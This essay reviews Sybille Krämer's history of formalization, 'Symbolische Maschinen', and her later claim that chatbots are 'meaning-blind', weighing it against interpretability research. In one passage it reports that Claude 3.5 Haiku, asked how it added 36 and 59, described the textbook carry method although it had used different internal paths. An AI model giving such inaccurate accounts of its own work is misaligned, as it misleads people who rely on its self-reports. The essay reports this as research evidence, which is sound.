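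On page 157 of *Symbolische Maschinen*, which Krämer and Bredekamp cite, Krämer treats Turing's definition as one of several mathematically equivalent definitions, alongside those of Gödel, Church, Kleene, Post and Markov. The same functions are computable under each. Adding tapes to Turing's machine doesn't let it compute more functions either. The reasons for giving Turing's definition a special place come from Krämer's later writings. Turing claimed to describe what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. He showed that symbolic and technical processes can be converted into each other, which she thinks Leibniz had already suspected. He also showed that one Turing machine can imitate all the others.

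The first reason mattered at the time because most of the rival definitions generalised known mathematical methods, so somebody might still find a completely different way of calculating. Turing broke calculation down into steps that occur in any method. According to Siefkes, the logician Martin Davis conjectured that only this convinced Kurt Gödel that the definitions had captured everything computable. But the American logician Emil Post published almost the same model in 1936, with a worker who walks along a row of boxes and makes or erases marks in them. The universal machine distinguishes Turing's work from Post's.

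### What no procedure can do

Gödel had already found a limit in 1931. In any formal system that is free of contradiction, includes elementary arithmetic and has rules that a machine could check, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof. Gödel used prime factors to code formulas and proofs as numbers, much as Leibniz had coded concepts. This let him construct a statement about numbers that, once decoded, amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved it, the system would prove something false. So there is no proof, and the statement is true. Adding it as an axiom gives a new system, which has another true statement it cannot prove. Gödel also showed that such a system cannot prove its own freedom from contradiction.

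Turing proved that no machine can decide certain questions about machines. The following argument is a later, simpler version of his. Suppose a table H could determine, for every table and every starting tape, whether the machine will ever stop. We could then use H to build a table D that, given the code of any table T, determines whether T would stop when started on its own code. If T would stop, D runs for ever, and if T would run for ever, D stops. When started on its own code, D therefore stops exactly when it runs for ever. This is impossible, so H cannot exist. Turing also showed how to describe the run of a machine in a logical formula. A procedure that decided the validity of every formula would therefore decide such questions about machines too, so Hilbert's decision procedure cannot exist either. Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion shortly before by a different method.

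For Peckhaus, Gödel's results ended Leibniz's programme, but they did not affect all its parts equally. Thiel counts four parts: a notation that mirrors the relations between things, a method that yields all truths one after another, a calculus in which every inference is a mere change of signs, and a procedure for settling disputes. Gödel ruled out the method for finding all truths even in arithmetic, the field whose calculability Leibniz, writing in 1708, wanted reasoning in every field to match. Church and Turing ruled out a general procedure for settling disputes. The calculus of inference held up very well, since Gödel had proved in his 1929 dissertation that the rules in Hilbert and Ackermann's textbook suffice to derive every universally valid formula.

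Krämer's thesis that truth becomes reducible to correctness therefore holds only in part. In arithmetic, there will always be truths that cannot be correctly derived in the given system, however well chosen its signs are.

### Rediscovery or inheritance?

Peckhaus argues that ideas were not handed down in a continuous line from Leibniz to Turing, although telling the story in this order suggests that they were. The logician Heinrich Scholz had compared Leibniz's appearance in logic to a sunrise, and Peckhaus replies that this sunrise took place behind clouds. In his view, the history of modern logic is one of unwitting rediscoveries, and Leibniz's ideas played no appreciable part in its origin.

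Peckhaus's evidence is mostly about who could have read what. Leibniz left his calculi in manuscript. An edition of 1839–40 included a few of them, but one of the most important, from 1686, came out only in 1903. Boole worked out his logic without knowing any of them, and learned of his predecessor soon after the *Laws of Thought* appeared. Ernst Schröder, the leading algebraist of logic in Germany, also designed his system independently. Alfred North Whitehead knew Leibniz's logic only from a French book of 1901, which came out after his own *Universal Algebra*. His co-author Bertrand Russell did know Leibniz well and wrote a book about him, but took no interest in the calculi at the time. Their *Principia Mathematica* does not mention Leibniz. Peckhaus thinks the mathematicians who did appeal to Leibniz mainly wanted an undisputed authority to impress the philosophers.

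The case is convincing for the logical calculi but weaker for Leibniz's influence as a whole. Peckhaus himself mentions some side routes, and he sees a direct, if branching, line from Leibniz through German work on combinations to Schröder's algebra. In 1845 a learned society in Leipzig offered a prize for restoring a geometrical calculus that Leibniz had sketched. Hermann Grassmann wrote an essay for it, and Whitehead later drew heavily on Grassmann, though it is impossible to say how much of Leibniz reached Whitehead this way. Boole probably owed something to Leibniz as well, through mathematics. Cambridge mathematicians had campaigned in the 1810s for Leibniz's notation d*y*/d*x*, and the calculus of operations grew out of treating d/d*x* as a sign that one can calculate with on its own.

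Wolfgang Lenzen, who has reconstructed Leibniz's logic with modern methods, reaches a very different conclusion. He argues that the system of 1686 is equivalent to Boole's algebra, and that histories which name Boole and 1847 as the basis of symbolic logic should name Leibniz and 1686 instead. Peckhaus calls this untenable, since the logicians who founded the modern systems did not build on the work of 1686. His concern is influence, and showing who learned from whom requires letters, editions and reading lists. Lenzen is tracing the history of an idea, which depends on when people first thought of it and whether later ideas have the same structure, so the 160-year gap between Leibniz and Boole does not rule out his claim.

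Krämer's subtitle describes the book as the history of an idea, and her main claim requires no more than that. She claims that people followed rules for signs without interpreting them long before there were computers, which can be true whether or not Boole had heard of Leibniz. The rediscovery even supports her claim a little, because two people who arrive at the same law independently are less likely to have been following a personal whim.

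Some of Krämer's wording implies a stronger connection. When she and Bredekamp write that Turing "further develops" what Leibniz had surmised, it sounds as though Turing took the idea from Leibniz, whereas Siefkes places Turing's work in the context of Hilbert's question and the other definitions of the 1930s. A history of how we *learned* to behave like machines, as she puts it on page 4, also has to include some teaching. There is plenty of it in written arithmetic and algebra, through al-Khwarizmi's translators, Ries, and the readers of Viète and Descartes. Boole belongs to this line too, since he learned his algebra from other mathematicians. The line of teaching leads to modern logic through their algebra and largely bypasses Leibniz's logical manuscripts.

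## How was the book taken up, and what does it imply about machine intelligence?

*Symbolische Maschinen* seems to have had a quiet start. The history-of-science bibliography IsisCB lists the book but no review of it, and no review from 1988 to 1992 has turned up elsewhere. Its reception therefore has to be traced through citations, which come mostly from people who study computers and media, apart from Peckhaus's criticism of the pages on Boole. *Das Ding namens Computer* cites the book when discussing definitions of the computer by its ability to calculate, which depend on whether calculation can be formalized. Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, brings Krämer's later term "operative writing" into sociological systems theory. The term refers to written systems, such as algebra, that serve to carry out operations. The book is also still used in teaching. *Seminarplan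 Kybernetik*, a reading list for a cybernetics course, assigns it for a session on analogue and digital in November 2025.

Bettina Heintz may have borrowed from Krämer in *Die Herrschaft der Regel* (1993), a sociologist's history of the foundations of the computer. Its first part is called "Symbolische Maschinen" and its third "Reale Maschinen" (real machines), the same contrast with which Krämer had opened her book. Heintz submitted her study as a Zurich dissertation in 1991/92, so she could have taken the phrase from Krämer, but the matching heading doesn't establish that she did. Unlike Krämer's history, hers begins with the dispute over the foundations of mathematics around 1900. It also has a chapter called "the assembly line in the head", which links mathematical formalism to the rationalization of work, whereas in Krämer's account people learned to act like machines at school.

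### Culture as something people do

Scholars used Krämer's work most widely in studying cultural techniques, socially learned practices in which people use symbols as tools. According to the *Zeitschrift für Medien- und Kulturforschung* (2010), the concept captures something that had distinguished German media research from English-speaking media research since the 1980s. In 2003, Krämer and Bredekamp set out a programme for studying cultural techniques, which used written decimal calculation as its model case and cited the 1988 book twice.

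Krämer and Bredekamp argued against scholars who treated culture as a text to interpret. They pointed out that the word "culture" comes from the Latin for tilling fields, and said that people who only look for meanings have little to say about a column of numbers. Edmund Husserl had described the formalization of science as a crisis in which formulas separated knowledge from experience. Krämer and Bredekamp replied that formulas make visible what nobody could otherwise see, and that science advances by making such things visible.

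A cultural technique need not be formal. A pianist who plays from a score follows written signs, but she also decides how loud "forte" should be. The 2003 programme thus makes formalization a special case of a much larger family of skills, and moves the emphasis from the rules to the people trained to follow them.

In *Vorlesungen zu Schrift und Zahl*, Wolfgang Ernst turns Krämer's remark on page 1 that we cannot tell stories with formal descriptions into a motto for his own field, media archaeology: counting instead of recounting. He leaves it to research on cultural techniques to explain how people replaced counting stones with written signs. Media archaeology begins when engineers put the signs back into matter, so that a device can carry out the operations instead of a person. For Krämer, a clerk calculating with a pencil is already running a machine, whereas Ernst thinks the important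 change comes when the operations no longer need a clerk.

### The place of the 38

In her 2014 essay, Krämer argues that formal procedures involve the senses, even though they ignore what signs mean. She calls formalization a kind of "linear spatialization". A calculation, like a diagram, uses relations in space to operate on things that are not in space, such as numbers.

If the clerk who adds 47 and 38 writes the 38 one place too far to the left, she gets 427 instead of 85, even if she follows the addition table without a mistake. In both cases she uses the same digits without thinking about their meaning, and only their position differs. The rules can do without meaning because the layout determines which digits she adds together.

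*Reflections on ‘operative iconicity’ and ‘artificial flatness’* stresses that written arithmetic, like a crossword puzzle or a chemical formula, uses the whole surface rather than a single line. Turing had considered this in 1936 and concluded that "the two-dimensional character of paper is no essential of computation". He was right that a procedure doesn't require two dimensions, since one can rewrite any sum on a tape. But columns help people, who would work more slowly and make more mistakes with the same sum on one long line. Even a tape keeps the signs in order, and without order 47 and 74 could not be told apart.

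The 2014 essay therefore completes the 1988 definition more than it corrects it. The definition already required written signs, and the essay explains what writing contributes. The emphasis late in the book does need correcting, because there Krämer presents the separation of signs from their interpretation as the basic idea and leaves the arrangement of the signs in the background.

### The mill and the calculator

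In her 1996 article, Krämer distinguishes a modest idea of artificial intelligence, in which engineers build real machines that run symbolic machines, from an ambitious one, in which the human mind is itself a kind of computer. She accepts the modest idea but rejects the ambitious one, and she denies that Leibniz was a forerunner of it.

Leibniz asks us to imagine a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until we could walk into it as we would a mill. Inside we would find parts pushing against one another, and nothing that explains a perception. He saw no conflict between this argument and his plan to mechanize reasoning. In Krämer's reading, a calculus prescribes how to reason reliably, and people need it because their minds don't work that way by themselves. If so, we can learn little about minds from the success of a calculating machine.

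The article explicitly limits this account to "non-connectionistic" technology. A connectionist system is a network of simple units, and its programmers adjust the strengths of the connections through training instead of writing them in as rules. Large language models are networks of this kind, trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. So the 1996 account does not apply to chatbots, and Krämer had to make a new case for them.

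### Not interpreting as a strength

In her January 2025 essay, Krämer asks how chatbots can give appropriate answers without understanding language. She considers them "meaning-blind", in that they process text without understanding it. She regards this as more than a defect, because she thinks people work well with machines that differ from them, just as a hammer is useful because it differs from a hand.

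Her main evidence is the "computer within us", in which eye, hand and brain worked together with signs, rules and paper. She finds a faint version of such uninterpreted processing in ordinary writing. A librarian can file an index card under the right letter without knowing anything about the book, and such filing lets readers find their way through a collection that none of them could survey.

To explain how filing words can lead to answering questions, Krämer starts with regularities that writers produce without noticing. In 1913 the mathematician Andrei Markov counted vowels and consonants in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. The next letter was a vowel about 13 percent of the time after a vowel and about 66 percent of the time after a consonant. The essay misattributes the poem to Gogol, but Krämer's book on the digital humanities from the same year, *Der Stachel des Digitalen*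 (2025), has the right author. The book argues that fluent readers have to overlook such patterns, but that these patterns are necessary to explain what chatbots do.

A language model uses far richer patterns, which it stores as positions in a space. Krämer's example is the German word "Bank", which can mean a financial institution or a bench. With invented numbers and only two axes, we can place "credit" at (6, 1), "pond" at (1, 6) and "Bank" at (3, 3), so that "Bank" is about 3.6 from both. If "credit" occurs in the same sentence and the program moves "Bank" halfway towards it, to (4.5, 2), the distance to "credit" falls to about 1.8 and the distance to "pond" rises to about 5.3. A reader would describe this change in distances as choosing a meaning.

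Real models learn how far each word should shift the others, and they use thousands of axes. Krämer mistakenly writes that a model has as many axes as parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), but her argument doesn't depend on this claim. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters but represented each token with 12,288 numbers, one for each axis.

She also claims that the distances hold information that no single text states. Given enough writing about European geography, a model could estimate how far Palermo is from Berlin even if no author ever mentioned it. She compares the result to a library, which holds knowledge that individuals can use but never take in as a whole.

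The last step, interpretation, is done by people. An airport display board shows rows of letters and digits, which become information only when passengers read them as departures. Krämer compares a text to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because the same written language lets people see meaningful sentences and lets a machine compute with tokens. Nunn (2025), in *Der Stachel des Digitalen*, a review that shares its title with Krämer's book, says that people suspend interpretation temporarily, while chatbots do so permanently. A pocket calculator never interprets its digits either, so this difference separates people from machines in general, not chatbots from earlier computers.

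According to Nunn, Krämer also refuses to count an exchange with a chatbot as communication, because communication requires understanding on both sides. She calls it "technical mediation" between a user and the collective memory stored in texts, and leaves the user to judge whether an answer is true.

### Gunkel, Fazi and a broken line

As Krämer presents him, the philosopher David Gunkel draws a more radical lesson from chatbots. He thinks they discredit the old belief that language belongs first of all to a living voice and an individual author. A critic may object that a chatbot has no access to the world beyond its signs, but Gunkel asks how certain we can be that people do, since everything they perceive and think passes through signs they have learned.

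Krämer accepts Gunkel's criticism of the old belief, but she suspects that he makes chatbots too human by treating them as the purest example of what human language has always been. She replies that people are also bodies with a metabolism and live among other bodies. This doesn't quite refute Gunkel, because someone who burns her hand on a stove may still need learned signs to think about what happened. But the burn itself does not depend on any text, so people's dealings with the world are not purely textual.

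M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation, objects to calling a chatbot's language fake or simulated. In Krämer's summary, she holds that chatbots operate with real language and meaning, and she explains them through synthesis, a concept from Kant and Hegel. In synthesis, as Kant describes it, the mind combines many experiences into a unified whole. Fazi finds a computational counterpart in how language models assemble structures into larger ones.

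Krämer likes the idea of assembling but not the tradition it comes from, because that tradition models the machine on the human mind. She proposes a different tradition, from the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull to Leibniz's art of combination, in which people gain knowledge by rearranging signs outside their heads. She concedes that token statistics are a serious difficulty for this proposal. Combinatorics needs a formal language, and formal languages are compositional, meaning that rules build the whole out of its parts, but token statistics no longer follow this principle.

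The value of "47" comes from the 4, the 7 and their places, and the 4 also contributes forty in "48" and "49". In a language model, the word "bank" makes no such fixed contribution to a sentence, and its position in the model's space shifts with the words around it. Krämer had listed compositional meaning in her 1996 article among the assumptions of the tradition that runs from Llull through Leibniz to Frege and Carnap. So by her own description, language models fall outside the tradition she wants to use to explain them.

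The break is less complete than this suggests, because a language model still runs on arithmetic that is formal in exactly Krämer's 1988 sense. The computer multiplies and adds numbers by fixed rules, and a clerk could do the same on paper. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the clerk would need about 200 billion steps per token, or more than 6,000 years at one step a second, which lends some support to Ernst's insistence on hardware. The patterns in the parameters are different, because no programmer wrote a rule that "credit" should shift "Bank" towards its financial meaning.

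Whoever wrote the clerk's addition table understood why it works, but nobody wrote the system's parameters with that understanding. Its makers, like its users, know how to operate it without knowing why it works. The link Krämer described between truth and correctness also fails here, since an inspector could confirm all 200 billion steps and the resulting sentence might still be false.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, shows how much learned arithmetic can differ from the arithmetic taught in school. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, while another determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they yield 95. When asked how it got the result, the model described the textbook method of adding the ones and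 carrying the 1.

Learned patterns and formal rules can also work together. Krämer's idea can be extended to a case she does not discuss, the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, drew on learned patterns to write the proof in 11 days. A proof checker, which is a symbolic machine in Krämer's 1988 sense, tested the steps by fixed rules.

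### How blind is meaning-blind?

The best-known argument on Krämer's side comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes back answers a native speaker might have given. He still does not understand Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

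Searle's man follows rules as Krämer's clerk does, but from a much thicker book, and both resemble the visitor to Leibniz's mill. Critics answered that even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rules and paper might. Searle replied that he could memorize the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. This is a good reply if understanding means what a Chinese speaker experiences, but it leaves open what the rulebook must contain to produce such good answers.

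Researchers can now examine something like the rulebook. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark tested Krämer's kind of geographical example. They fed the names of nearly 40,000 places into Llama 2, a family of models trained only on text, and fitted a simple linear formula that converts the network's internal numbers into latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the formula accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places they had held back from the fitting. So a map of the world can be recovered from the distances, much as Krämer expected.

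Even if a map can be recovered from a model's internal numbers, the model might not use it to produce its answers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the effect of changing these numbers. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completed with "Austin". The sentence doesn't name Texas, but the researchers found a pattern of activity that stands for Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas result may not generalize.

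These results are hard to reconcile with the term "meaning-blind" if it implies that nothing in the model corresponds to what a text is about, but not if it only denies human understanding. Krämer needs only the weaker claim, and her account of distances almost implies that such patterns exist. Near the end of the essay, she writes that language models develop "non-human forms of meaning, understanding, cognition, and intelligence", which suggests that "meaning-blind" is too strong for her own position.

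Her other premise, that chatbots operate in a purely textual universe, became outdated sooner. The essay sets image generation aside, and she adds that models lack reference to the world "at least at the current stage". Leading models now accept photographs, and a photograph of a cat depends on the cat, whether or not anyone has written about it. The way software processes pictures still fits her account of distances well. It typically cuts a picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers, as it does with tokens. Her own example of software that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs already works this way.

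Models that act through tools go further. When an AI agent writes a program, runs it and gets an error, the error depends on what the computer did, not on what people once wrote about computers. The agent can then change the program and try again. Krämer could say that the agent still only handles signs, because the error message is text. But a pilot flying through cloud also relies on reading instruments, and nobody would say that the pilot's world is purely textual.

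This leaves her argument against Gunkel, that people are living bodies. A camera and a connection to other software don't give a model a metabolism, or make anything good or bad for it in the way that food and injury are for an animal. If a chatbot wrongly describes a mushroom as edible, the user who eats it falls ill, but the chatbot is unaffected.
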